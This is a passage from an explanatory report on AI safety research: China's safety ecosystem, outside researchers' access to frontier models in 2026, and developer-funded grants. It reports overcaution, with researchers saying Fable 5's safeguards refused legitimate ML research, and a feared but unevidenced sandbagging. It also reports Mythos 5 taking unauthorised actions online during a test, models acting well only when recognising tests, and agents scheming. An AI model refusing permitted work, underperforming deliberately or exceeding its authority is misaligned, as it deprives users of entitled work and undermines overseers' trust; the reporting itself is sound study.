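Chinese developers are a useful comparison because they have far fewer independent safety groups around them. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and describes independent Chinese work as having "basically no money". Part of the reason is that Chinese charities must by law work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or find an approved local partner, so a foreign donor can't simply set up a Chinese equivalent of METR.

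State-backed institutions therefore do much of the work, though most have other priorities. The most active is Shanghai AI Lab, which accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese safety research kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing group that studies and promotes AI safety. The lab has a dedicated safety programme, but it also trains its own family of models, InternLM. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed body, also does some safety work and trains models. The distinction between developers and outside researchers is fairly clear in the United States but much less so in China.

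Universities had the largest role in AI safety research in China when Concordia AI surveyed the field in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The survey found 11 groups, mostly at universities, with a senior researcher who had guided at least three papers on the safety of frontier models over the previous year or so. Of the eight groups with a leading researcher who held a major research honour, five were at universities, two at companies (ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia) and one at Shanghai AI Lab. Output rose from an average of six papers a month in 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the six months before the report. Alignment was the most popular subject, and very little of the work tried to explain what happens inside frontier models. The survey is more than two years old, so the balance may have shifted.

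Chinese companies appear to do less safety research of their own. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Asia Society's account of China's main AI conference, says the leading Chinese companies generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. The authorities mostly care about politically sensitive content and information security, so a company can satisfy them without studying catastrophic risks. Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with less of it for testing. That may be true, but companies that want the limits lifted also have an interest in saying so.

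The research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. They released about 95 models each on average, and many must have been minor versions for which a separate safety report would matter less. It is harder to excuse that no major Chinese developer has published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control for any frontier text model. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, though the leading ones have published safety reports for some major releases.

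The Chinese government hasn't compensated by creating a large testing body. It launched its counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at universities and state-backed institutions, with no budget or staff of its own, according to ChinaTalk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed the network mainly to join international discussions, and that promoting AI for economic growth was a more immediate priority. Some companies may now be doing more. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a new safety department at ByteDance.

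### Whether outside work has replaced inside work

Chinese companies seem to do less safety research than developers elsewhere, although China has few independent groups to do it for them. One might expect the opposite if free outside research were the main reason developers neglect safety. But this is weak evidence against crowding out, because Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories also publish research that companies can use for free, and Chinese companies face different rules and have fewer chips.

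Western developers' choice of topics gives a slightly better clue. Interpretability was the second-largest category in Delaney's count, even though many outside researchers also study it. Academics can work on it without the largest models and publish the results easily, so developers would have little reason to take it up if they mainly avoided what outsiders were already doing. Research on bias fits the crowding-out theory better, because Strauss and his co-authors found that only academics now give it attention. But companies had commercial reasons to drop that subject whether or not universities studied it. On the whole, what a company stands to gain or lose from a topic seems to explain its choices better than what outsiders are doing.

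Neither study tests whether developers did less safety research because outsiders did more. Testing that would require knowing what a developer spent on a problem before and after outsiders took it up, and how its spending changed on similar problems that outsiders ignored. Published papers are a poor substitute for this data, because a company that published fewer papers on a topic while universities published more might have cut the research, solved the problem or just stopped publishing. Developers could provide better evidence, without revealing their methods, by reporting each year how many staff and how much computing power they devote to each area of safety research.

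## What access outside researchers need, and what they get

Outside researchers can do only the safety work that their access to a model allows. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot can test its answers but can't examine the computations that produced them. Developers decide who gets which kind of access. *Position Paper* (2024), on model access in AI governance, points out that access can differ between a company's own staff, regulators, safety organisations, other researchers and the public. A government tester may therefore be able to run experiments that a professor can't.

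### What each level of access makes possible

Most researchers reach closed models through an API, which, unlike a chat window, lets a program send the requests. This matters when testing for rare failures. To be 95% sure that a model gives dangerous instructions no more than once in 10,000 requests, a tester would have to send about 30,000 requests, too many to type by hand, and get no dangerous answer.

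Some answers are too rare for even automated testing to find. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. An ordinary user sees only the token picked. A researcher who can see the probabilities can supply a dangerous answer herself, read off the probability of each token in turn and multiply them. The result is the probability that the model would give that exact answer, even if it is as low as one in a billion.

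Fine-tuning helps researchers tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely doesn't display it. A developer may claim to have removed a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin. If a little training on related material brings the knowledge back, the developer had only hidden it. Researchers also need fine-tuning to find out how easily a customer could train the safeguards away. For some of these experiments, the researcher has to choose what the training penalises, or reward the model for results, which can't be done just by uploading example answers.

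With a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, evaluators don't have to remove the refusals themselves. If a model refuses to write a computer virus, a tester can't tell whether it could have written one. This matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and someone who stole the model could remove them.

Access to internal computations may help researchers find out whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test. A researcher could look for a pattern in the model's internal values that appears during obvious tests but not in ordinary use, and then check whether it also appears in the safety test. Finding it there would show only that the pattern accompanies good behaviour. She would have to change the values while the model is running to find out whether the pattern causes that behaviour, and she couldn't do this if the developer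 only let her read them.

A researcher with the weights on her own machines could do all of this, and the developer couldn't watch her work, alter the model halfway through or withdraw it. Developers could offer many of the same experiments remotely, as Charnock and colleagues propose, but the developers would choose which ones to allow. A researcher needs her own copy of the weights to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy using methods the developer hasn't thought of.

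Even the weights don't show how a model came to behave as it does. A high score on a safety test means little if the training data included the test's questions and answers, and the surest way to check whether it did is to search the data. To learn when a model started to flatter its users, researchers need checkpoints, the copies a developer saves at intervals during training. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites a DeepMind study that followed the game-playing program AlphaZero through its training. It also suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have.

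### What researchers lacked in 2023 and 2024

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (October 2023), Bucknall and Trager tried to work out the least access that different kinds of safety research need. They sorted access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and getting answers, with or without their probabilities), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and background information such as training data, checkpoints and design details. Bucknall examined how often published papers had relied on each category. He also interviewed AI researchers about how they worked with models, how access affected their choices and what they expected to change. The interviews were important because a count of published papers leaves out projects that researchers gave up for lack of access.

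Some researchers gave up studying behaviour that appears only in the largest models, because they couldn't get access to those models and smaller ones were no substitute. Others could run experiments showing that a model had an ability but couldn't explain why, because the developer hadn't said how it designed or trained the model.

People who evaluated models were better off, because they mostly asked models questions and judged the answers. An ordinary API was often enough for this, though they preferred to fine-tune the model first. They expected to need more access later, because they thought they would learn too little about future models from behavioural tests alone. Interpretability researchers needed the most access, since they had to read and modify a model's internal computations. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for judging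 whether a model is safe, but disagreed about whether the field would develop them.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers with relevant projects. It would show output probabilities, allow at least simple fine-tuning, and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. It would also identify exactly which model a researcher was using and keep old versions available after new ones came out. Otherwise, if a developer replaced a model halfway through a study, researchers could not repeat the first half.

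In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed the access that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection offered outside researchers. They interviewed outside researchers and read the companies' policies, mostly in March and April 2024, then updated their account of the policies that August. The Mozilla Foundation supported the work.

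Researchers could sample from many of the models through an API, and fine-tune them, but often couldn't get the base model (the version before training to follow instructions), model families, or the filters that check requests and answers. Most developers weren't clear enough about which version of a model researchers were using. None of the leading developers opened its training data. Doing so could have exposed them to lawsuits and embarrassment and helped their competitors. None shared any information about how people used its models. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had used an EU law on large online platforms to ask Microsoft for data on the public's use of its Copilot assistant.

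Some developers brought in outsiders before release, but mainly to study risks that the company already considered important. Harrington and Vermeulen worried that companies could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. They didn't show that companies had rejected particular projects for these reasons, which would be difficult because the selection process wasn't very transparent. They recommended that policymakers set up a programme in which an independent body decides who gets access.

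### How far outsiders are behind in 2026

Both surveys focused mainly on what researchers could do with models the public could already use, but by 2026 the best models were often unavailable to the public. In *Model access for third-parties*, a July post on the forum LessWrong, Nardo (2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outside safety researchers can use. The five possible causes below are ordered from most to least serious in Nardo's view.

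1. The developer never releases its best model, or gives it only to partners such as the military.
2. It releases the model, but its own staff have had it for months by then.
3. The public version refuses requests that the internal version accepts.
4. Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as insiders do, or the developer limits how much they can use it.
5. Staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks and outsiders can't.

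Nardo ranked non-release first because the US government had begun to intervene in releases, and also expected vetting and added safeguards to lengthen the delays. Nardo's post gave perhaps a 10% chance that the current generation of models would be the last that almost anyone could buy. One commenter was very surprised that Nardo thought this plausible, since AI companies need better products to keep their revenue growing. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.1, to the general public in September.

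Nardo worried less about cost, because donors might pay billions of dollars for AI labour if developers sold it without a markup. Donors may do that for a well-connected nonprofit, but they are much less likely to do it for most academics, who can seldom afford even to rent chips.

The post is mainly about using models to do research faster, for example by having them write code or run experiments. Studying the models themselves requires different access, and one commenter wrote that people who do this benefit most from fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the opening of a model's answer and see how the model continues. An evaluator may need all of this for a few weeks with the safeguards off, while a theorist who wants help with proofs needs only the ordinary API, but every day and without refusals. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have tested unreleased models,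 but as far as Nardo knew, neither could use the developers' best internal models to speed up its own work.

Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and uses a forecast to illustrate what could be lost because of the delay. The table gives speed-ups for software research and development. A speed-up of 2 means people work twice as fast with AI as without it.

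| Date in the forecast | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders' speed-up, three months behind | Outsiders' speed-up, six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In May 2029, outsiders with a three-month delay have the models that insiders had in February, which give a speed-up of 84. In the forecast, each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the one before, so the same delay puts outsiders further and further behind. If the speed-up instead doubled every three months, a three-month delay would always leave outsiders working at half the insiders' speed. With a three-month delay, insiders are 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as fast in May 2029. With a six-month delay, the ratio grows from 1.9 to about 190 over the same period.

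The table is based on a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan also used, and nobody has observed anything like its later figures. Nardo put question marks next to the outsiders' speed-ups for June 2028 and thinks the table as a whole overstates the gap, because much of outsiders' work gains less from AI than programming does. From such figures, Nardo suggests that equal access might help more than having ten times as many people in outside organisations. The 2029 rows would support that, but on the 2028 figures equal access would less than double the outsiders' speed, and hiring would probably help more.

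Another argument for outside access doesn't depend on the forecast. Only one company can be in the lead, so most people who work on safety, including those at other developers, will be outside it. The commenter who made this point added that the leading company may let only a few of its own staff use its best model. But the commenter was fairly hopeful about access for studying models, because companies will want to rely less on trusting their employees. A fine-tuning service that is safe to offer to an employee who might steal secrets would also be easier to open to outsiders.

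### Mythos, Fable and the American government

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners instead of selling it to everyone. The model was good at finding software flaws, an ability that attackers could use as well as defenders. The partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, were mostly technology companies and operators of important infrastructure. Anthropic explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few safety researchers would qualify by that standard. Nardo notes that better security wouldn't have helped researchers get access either, because Anthropic hadn't chosen the partners for being the most secure.

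OpenAI had already limited a model's release in 2019, when it made GPT-2 available in stages, citing the danger of disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recalls this example and accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than the public. It objects that nobody has published the criteria or provided an appeal for those left out. In June an executive order set out a voluntary arrangement under which the US government would get access to certain models before any other partner. The threshold for which models are covered is classified.

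Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, a week after the order. Three days later, on 12 June, the US commerce secretary directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. The government cited national security and pointed to a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that adversaries might use. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrower than the government did. The controls ended after Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

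A researcher at a British university lost access to Fable 5 that week along with everyone else, and no agreement with Anthropic would have helped. Anthropic's foreign staff couldn't use the two models either. However, the directive didn't cover models the government hadn't heard of. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports such controls, considers this an important gap because companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside learns of them.

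Once Fable 5 was available again, some researchers found that its safeguards interfered with their work. Several people complained in reply to Nardo, who had written that no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining about refusals. One said that limits on cybersecurity had recently been a huge problem for research on AI control, even with an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, reported being blocked fairly often during about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through strategy. Another said the system switched the conversation to Opus after they asked about a claim that the human brain is undertrained by the standards of machine learning.

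Researchers gave conflicting reports about using Fable for machine-learning research. One called it "unusable" for some of this work because the safeguards blocked anything to do with pre-training, even on toy models, and seemed more likely to block unusual designs. This researcher suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors rather than protecting the public. A second researcher had used about two million tokens on similar work, including an unusual design, without a refusal. When asked for examples, the first researcher admitted giving up after fewer attempts than they had remembered, in a conversation that had begun with Opus. Both thought something earlier in that conversation might have triggered the block.

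The first researcher also feared that Fable might deliberately do poor work on requests it didn't refuse, and so stopped using it for such research. Nobody offered evidence that this happened. But outsiders can't easily rule it out, and researchers who can't trust a tool may stop using it even if it works.

These comments come from a handful of forum users, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, so they don't show how often researchers get refusals now. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but another commenter knew of no similar programme for research on AI itself. A METR employee wrote that having to work under Fable's safeguards all the time "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D".

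Outsiders can't easily find out who has special access. METR had said publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and a commenter reported that Apollo Research did not have Fable without its limits on AI research. METR had made no public statement about its access to models other than those whose evaluations it had already published. One commenter thought this silence sensible, because a company that helps one group may face requests from all the others. Another replied that companies can easily ignore such requests, and that evaluators who keep quiet make it harder to complain when access is poor. The second argument seems stronger for a model that is already on sale, because there is no unreleased product to keep secret.

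### The UK AI Security Institute loses and regains access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners and Fable 5.1 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter limits on cybersecurity and biology, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. This time, the Financial Times reported, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations but not to the institute. The EU's cybersecurity agency got only the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

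Without early access, the institute lost the chance to help Anthropic fix faults before the model's release. In September 2025 Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, versions the public couldn't use, and data from the classifiers that screen requests. Their findings led it to change its defences. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers who get a model only after launch can still find faults, but too late for the company to fix them before anyone uses it. The institute also had a particular reason to want this model. In August it had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, though Anthropic later said that the test had deliberately removed the model's restrictions and given it internet access.

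Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It said it was restricting Mythos 5.1 to a limited number of vetted organisations, all American for now. It also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute.

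On 25 September news organisations reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, since a model that can break into American systems is less dangerous once engineers have repaired them. The other reported reason, which had less to do with danger, was that the US should go first "because they're American companies", a phrase quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

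British officials feared that Washington would become the only place where frontier models were reviewed. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups from the American left and right had already asked the administration to publish its AI security framework because outsiders could not tell what the reviews involved.

The White House changed its position in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC also reports that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That would fit the timing, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed it and had given the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. OpenAI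 had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the restriction didn't apply to every American model at that point.

Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. The British government generally doesn't say which models it is testing. When Narayan was asked in January 2026 whether four other developers had given the institute the same access as Google DeepMind, he replied that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When he was asked in October how long the renewed access would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed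 about the permanence of any outcome".

A government can stop a developer from giving researchers access even when the developer is willing, so critics who blame poor access in 2026 on developers' reluctance are only partly right. Britain could send a minister to Washington to argue its case because it has the best-funded public institute of its kind. A university laboratory that lost access to a model would have to rely on someone else to argue its case.

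### Working on open-weight models instead

Researchers who can't get access to a closed model often use an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights for download. They can fine-tune it, remove its refusals, and read and modify its internal computations without permission. Nobody can ban them for trying to bypass its safeguards, and a colleague can repeat the experiment years later on an identical copy. For academics under pressure to publish, these are good reasons to choose an open-weight model even when they could get limited access to a better closed one.

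Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release its training data or checkpoints. Pythia, a family of models small enough to reproduce on academic hardware, is an exception. Its makers published both so that others could study how models change during training, but Pythia is years old and far less capable than current models.

Larger open-weight models are more useful for safety research but harder to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, even at one byte per parameter. Holding it in memory takes at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and full fine-tuning takes several times as many. The academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed typically had far fewer GPUs, so a research group may be free to use a model however it likes but lack the hardware to load it.

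Some findings from open-weight models apply well beyond them. If researchers train a small model to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, they show that this is possible, and developers can't dismiss it as speculation. Methods can carry over too. Researchers can first try a new technique for finding hidden behaviour on a model with deliberately planted behaviour, and it hardly matters how capable that model is. Measurements carry over less well. If an open-weight model deceives its users in 2% of trials, that is very weak evidence of how often Claude or GPT-6 Astra does.

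The most obvious reason is a difference in ability. Some of the researchers Bucknall interviewed wanted to study behaviour that smaller models don't have at all. This problem shrinks when open-weight models catch up. RUSI reports that some have come close to closed models on tests of hacking skill, but that closed models still lead in the most difficult kind, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. The transfer experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite used models far smaller than frontier models.

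Two equally capable models may also behave differently because their developers trained them on different data and rewarded different answers. A company that trains its model heavily against flattery may have solved a problem common in open-weight models, or may have created one that open-weight models don't have. Outsiders can't estimate the difference without knowing how the company trained its model, and Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that this information was missing.

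A closed model is also sold as part of a larger system. Fable 5 had classifiers around it that could block a request or pass it to Opus 4.8, whereas a downloaded model has no such filters unless the user adds them. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the whole system, but the filters may also add weaknesses that nobody could find by studying the model alone.

Outside researchers can check whether some of their results on open-weight models hold for a closed model by repeating the tests through its API, if its terms of service allow this. For example, they can learn whether an attack developed on an open-weight model also works on the closed one. But many of the most interesting results concern what happens inside a model, and researchers can't check these through an API. Two models may give the same bad answer for different reasons, and a repair that works in one may do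 nothing in the other. To find out, someone has to look inside the closed model, usually an employee of the company that built it.

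## What developers' grants have paid for, and whether they compromise independence

Developers support outside safety research with cash, free use of their models and their own researchers' time. The table lists the main programmes they fund, alone or with others.

| Programme | Size | Who pays | Who chooses recipients | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google | OpenAI | No overall account from OpenAI |
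| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | At first an independent institute; the companies' industry body has managed the fund since 2025 | Some, including a test of virology knowledge |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £27 million | The British government, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and 12 other partners | Reviewers and a board convened by the UK AI Security Institute | Too early for most projects |
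| Anthropic's fellowship (2025) | No public total | Anthropic | Anthropic | Papers by most of the first group |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026) | No public total | OpenAI | OpenAI | None yet; it ends in February 2027 |

### Early grants from OpenAI and the industry's joint fund

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered university groups, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year grant of $150,000, half for living expenses and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, but OpenAI listed the subjects it preferred, which were close to what its Superalignment team already studied.

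Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, one of the winners, reported that fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded (*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). Its grant supports a doctoral student's research on mechanistic interpretability, and the student's own plan formed the core of the proposal. The department announced the award six months after OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients or a report on what they found. Some researchers acknowledge the grants in their papers, but those papers can't show how many funded projects failed.

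The AI Safety Fund has paid mostly for tests. It invited its first recipients to apply and would support only research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Recipients therefore could not use the grants to look for faults in a model before its release.

For its second round, the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It chose 11 from over 100 and paid out more than $5 million, the industry body reported in December 2025 (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Four recipients were universities and the rest were nonprofits and firms. Apollo Research got money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and Morgan State University got money to compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

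The Frontier Model Forum has described two results in some detail, both in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit, wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus research and shared them with safety teams, regulators and academics, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. In SecureBio's own paper on the test, OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio published this alarming finding about OpenAI's product even though OpenAI had helped pay for the fund. Nemesys Insights, a firm, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025 these had still not been checked to make sure they wouldn't help an attacker.

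Because regulators ask for such results, the fund may have paid for some tests that the companies would otherwise have done themselves. Delaney and colleagues still thought that outside evaluation research might be worth funding.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, and its researchers helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60 projects, about one in 13 of the applications. The winners came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

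One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act as possible, to reduce its incentive to deceive. This is safety by design, one of the approaches that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. The pool that developers pay into therefore supports work they would probably not have done themselves. Defenders of the arrangement say this is the purpose of outside funding.

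It is too early to judge the results, because the institute announced the awards in February 2026 and recommended that projects last six months to two years. The programme's future is also uncertain. In February the institute promised a second round that summer, but it later told applicants on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*).

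OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) makes up about a fifth of the fund and would pay for about 12 projects of average size. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The grant is about 0.04% of that, or a little over three hours' revenue. It is only part of OpenAI's safety spending, which also has to cover the company's own researchers and their computing power. OpenAI would hardly notice the saving if it stopped giving, while a research group that lost an average grant of £450,000 might have to let people go.

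### Fellowships

Fellows work more closely with a developer than most grant recipients do. OpenAI (2026) offers its safety fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from its staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*). Each fellow should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or dataset. The first group started on 14 September 2026.

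OpenAI gives fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems. A fellow may talk every week to someone who works on an unreleased model and still be unable to run an experiment on it. The mentor can warn the fellow if a project is likely to be useless or OpenAI has already tried it, though confidentiality may limit how much the mentor can explain.

Anthropic has run a similar fellowship since 2025. Its fellows also get a stipend, a computing budget and mentors, and they mostly use open-weight models and public APIs. When it opened applications for 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of its first group had produced papers. One of the best known is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which fellows co-wrote. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists.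 The second model also came to prefer owls. Developers often train models on text from other models, and a filter that removes bad content would miss a trait passed on in this way. The fellowship has therefore produced at least one result that is awkward for AI companies, including Anthropic, which paid for the work.

Anthropic also gives free credits to safety researchers who don't have a fellowship. It doesn't appear to have published what the researchers produced with them. Lavinda found that this is common among such schemes.

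### Cash and credits

A group can use a cash grant to hire a researcher, rent chips from any cloud company or pay for a rival developer's model. It can use credits only on the service of the developer that gave them, and must follow that developer's terms. Credits don't pay salaries, so a group with no other money may be unable to use them.

The British biosecurity laboratory announced in October 2026 is the largest example so far. It is meant to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI is to give £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its models through a biodefence programme, according to Stan. Anthropic is to give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The government's £100 million in cash has to cover everything else, presumably including biologists and equipment. The government did not say what period its money would cover,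 and had not named a director or a site. Earlier that month, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research.

A company usually values credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what the service costs to provide. Suppose that requests sold for £1 cost the company 40p to answer (the figure is invented). A gift announced as £100 million in credits would then cost the company £40 million if researchers used all of it, and £10 million if they used a quarter. The company would lose more only if the researchers would otherwise have paid, or if it had to turn away paying customers to serve them.

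Credits could be worth more or less to a researcher than their stated value. Someone who needs to send a model a million test questions would use their full value, while a mathematician would get very little from them. Credits can also come with something that isn't for sale, such as access to a model without its usual refusals. But they tie the research to one supplier, so a group that has built its experiments around Claude or GPT may have to start again if the credits stop.

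### How a payer can influence research

A company that pays for research can influence it without anyone falsifying a result. It can choose the topic, choose the recipient or control publication, and it can influence researchers who hope for more of its money or a job there.

Funders probably influence research most through the choice of topic, because every programme here has preferred subjects. A study of emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, would have been hard to fit into the AI Safety Fund's second round. Each study that a company pays for may be sound, while together they leave out whatever the company would rather not know. Fabbri and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 studies of this effect, mostly in health research. In the 19 that compared topics by funder, industry tended to favour questions about products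 and activities that it could sell. This finding applies well to AI, since Delaney's and Strauss's groups found a similar bias in what AI companies publish themselves.

OpenAI chose fewer than one applicant in 50, so it could have rejected everyone who had criticised it and still had plenty of good proposals. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders can't check because they can't see which applicants it rejected.

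Control of publication varies by agreement. Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether funders would have to approve their papers. UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), written before OpenAI joined, that any restrictions would depend on the project and its source of funding. It told applicants to check before releasing results, and said projects funded by venture capital were the most likely to face commercial restrictions.

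Some restrictions on publication exist to protect the public. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, funded a laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners carry out a biological procedure. One group had an AI model and the other had only the internet. When the Forum announced the trial, it said that an independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. That is better than leaving the decision to the companies whose models are being tested. But if such a board withholds a result without saying so, outsiders can't tell whether the result was dangerous or didn't exist.

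The hope of a job may be the hardest influence to detect, because it can affect research without the company doing anything. Anthropic says roughly four in ten of its first fellows later joined the company full-time. This hiring helps Anthropic's safety work, and many fellows presumably applied because they wanted to work there. But a fellow who hopes to be hired has a reason to choose a project that the company's staff will like, and perhaps to describe a bad result gently.

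### What sponsorship did in other fields

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less well.

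The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only those measures would have missed the difference in results. That difference could come from choices made before a trial starts, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or from leaving bad results unpublished. Some of it may be innocent, if companies pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

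How far this applies to AI depends on the arrangement. A drug company that sponsors a trial is paying for a test of its own product, and it often helped to design the test. A developer that hires a firm to test its new model is in much the same position, so some bias towards reassuring results seems likely. A developer that pays a mathematician to prove theorems about debate is in a different position, because the theorems don't affect whether it can sell its current model. The review's comparison of reported harms is the closest match to a safety test, but it was inconclusive. It drew on only four papers, and the ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93.

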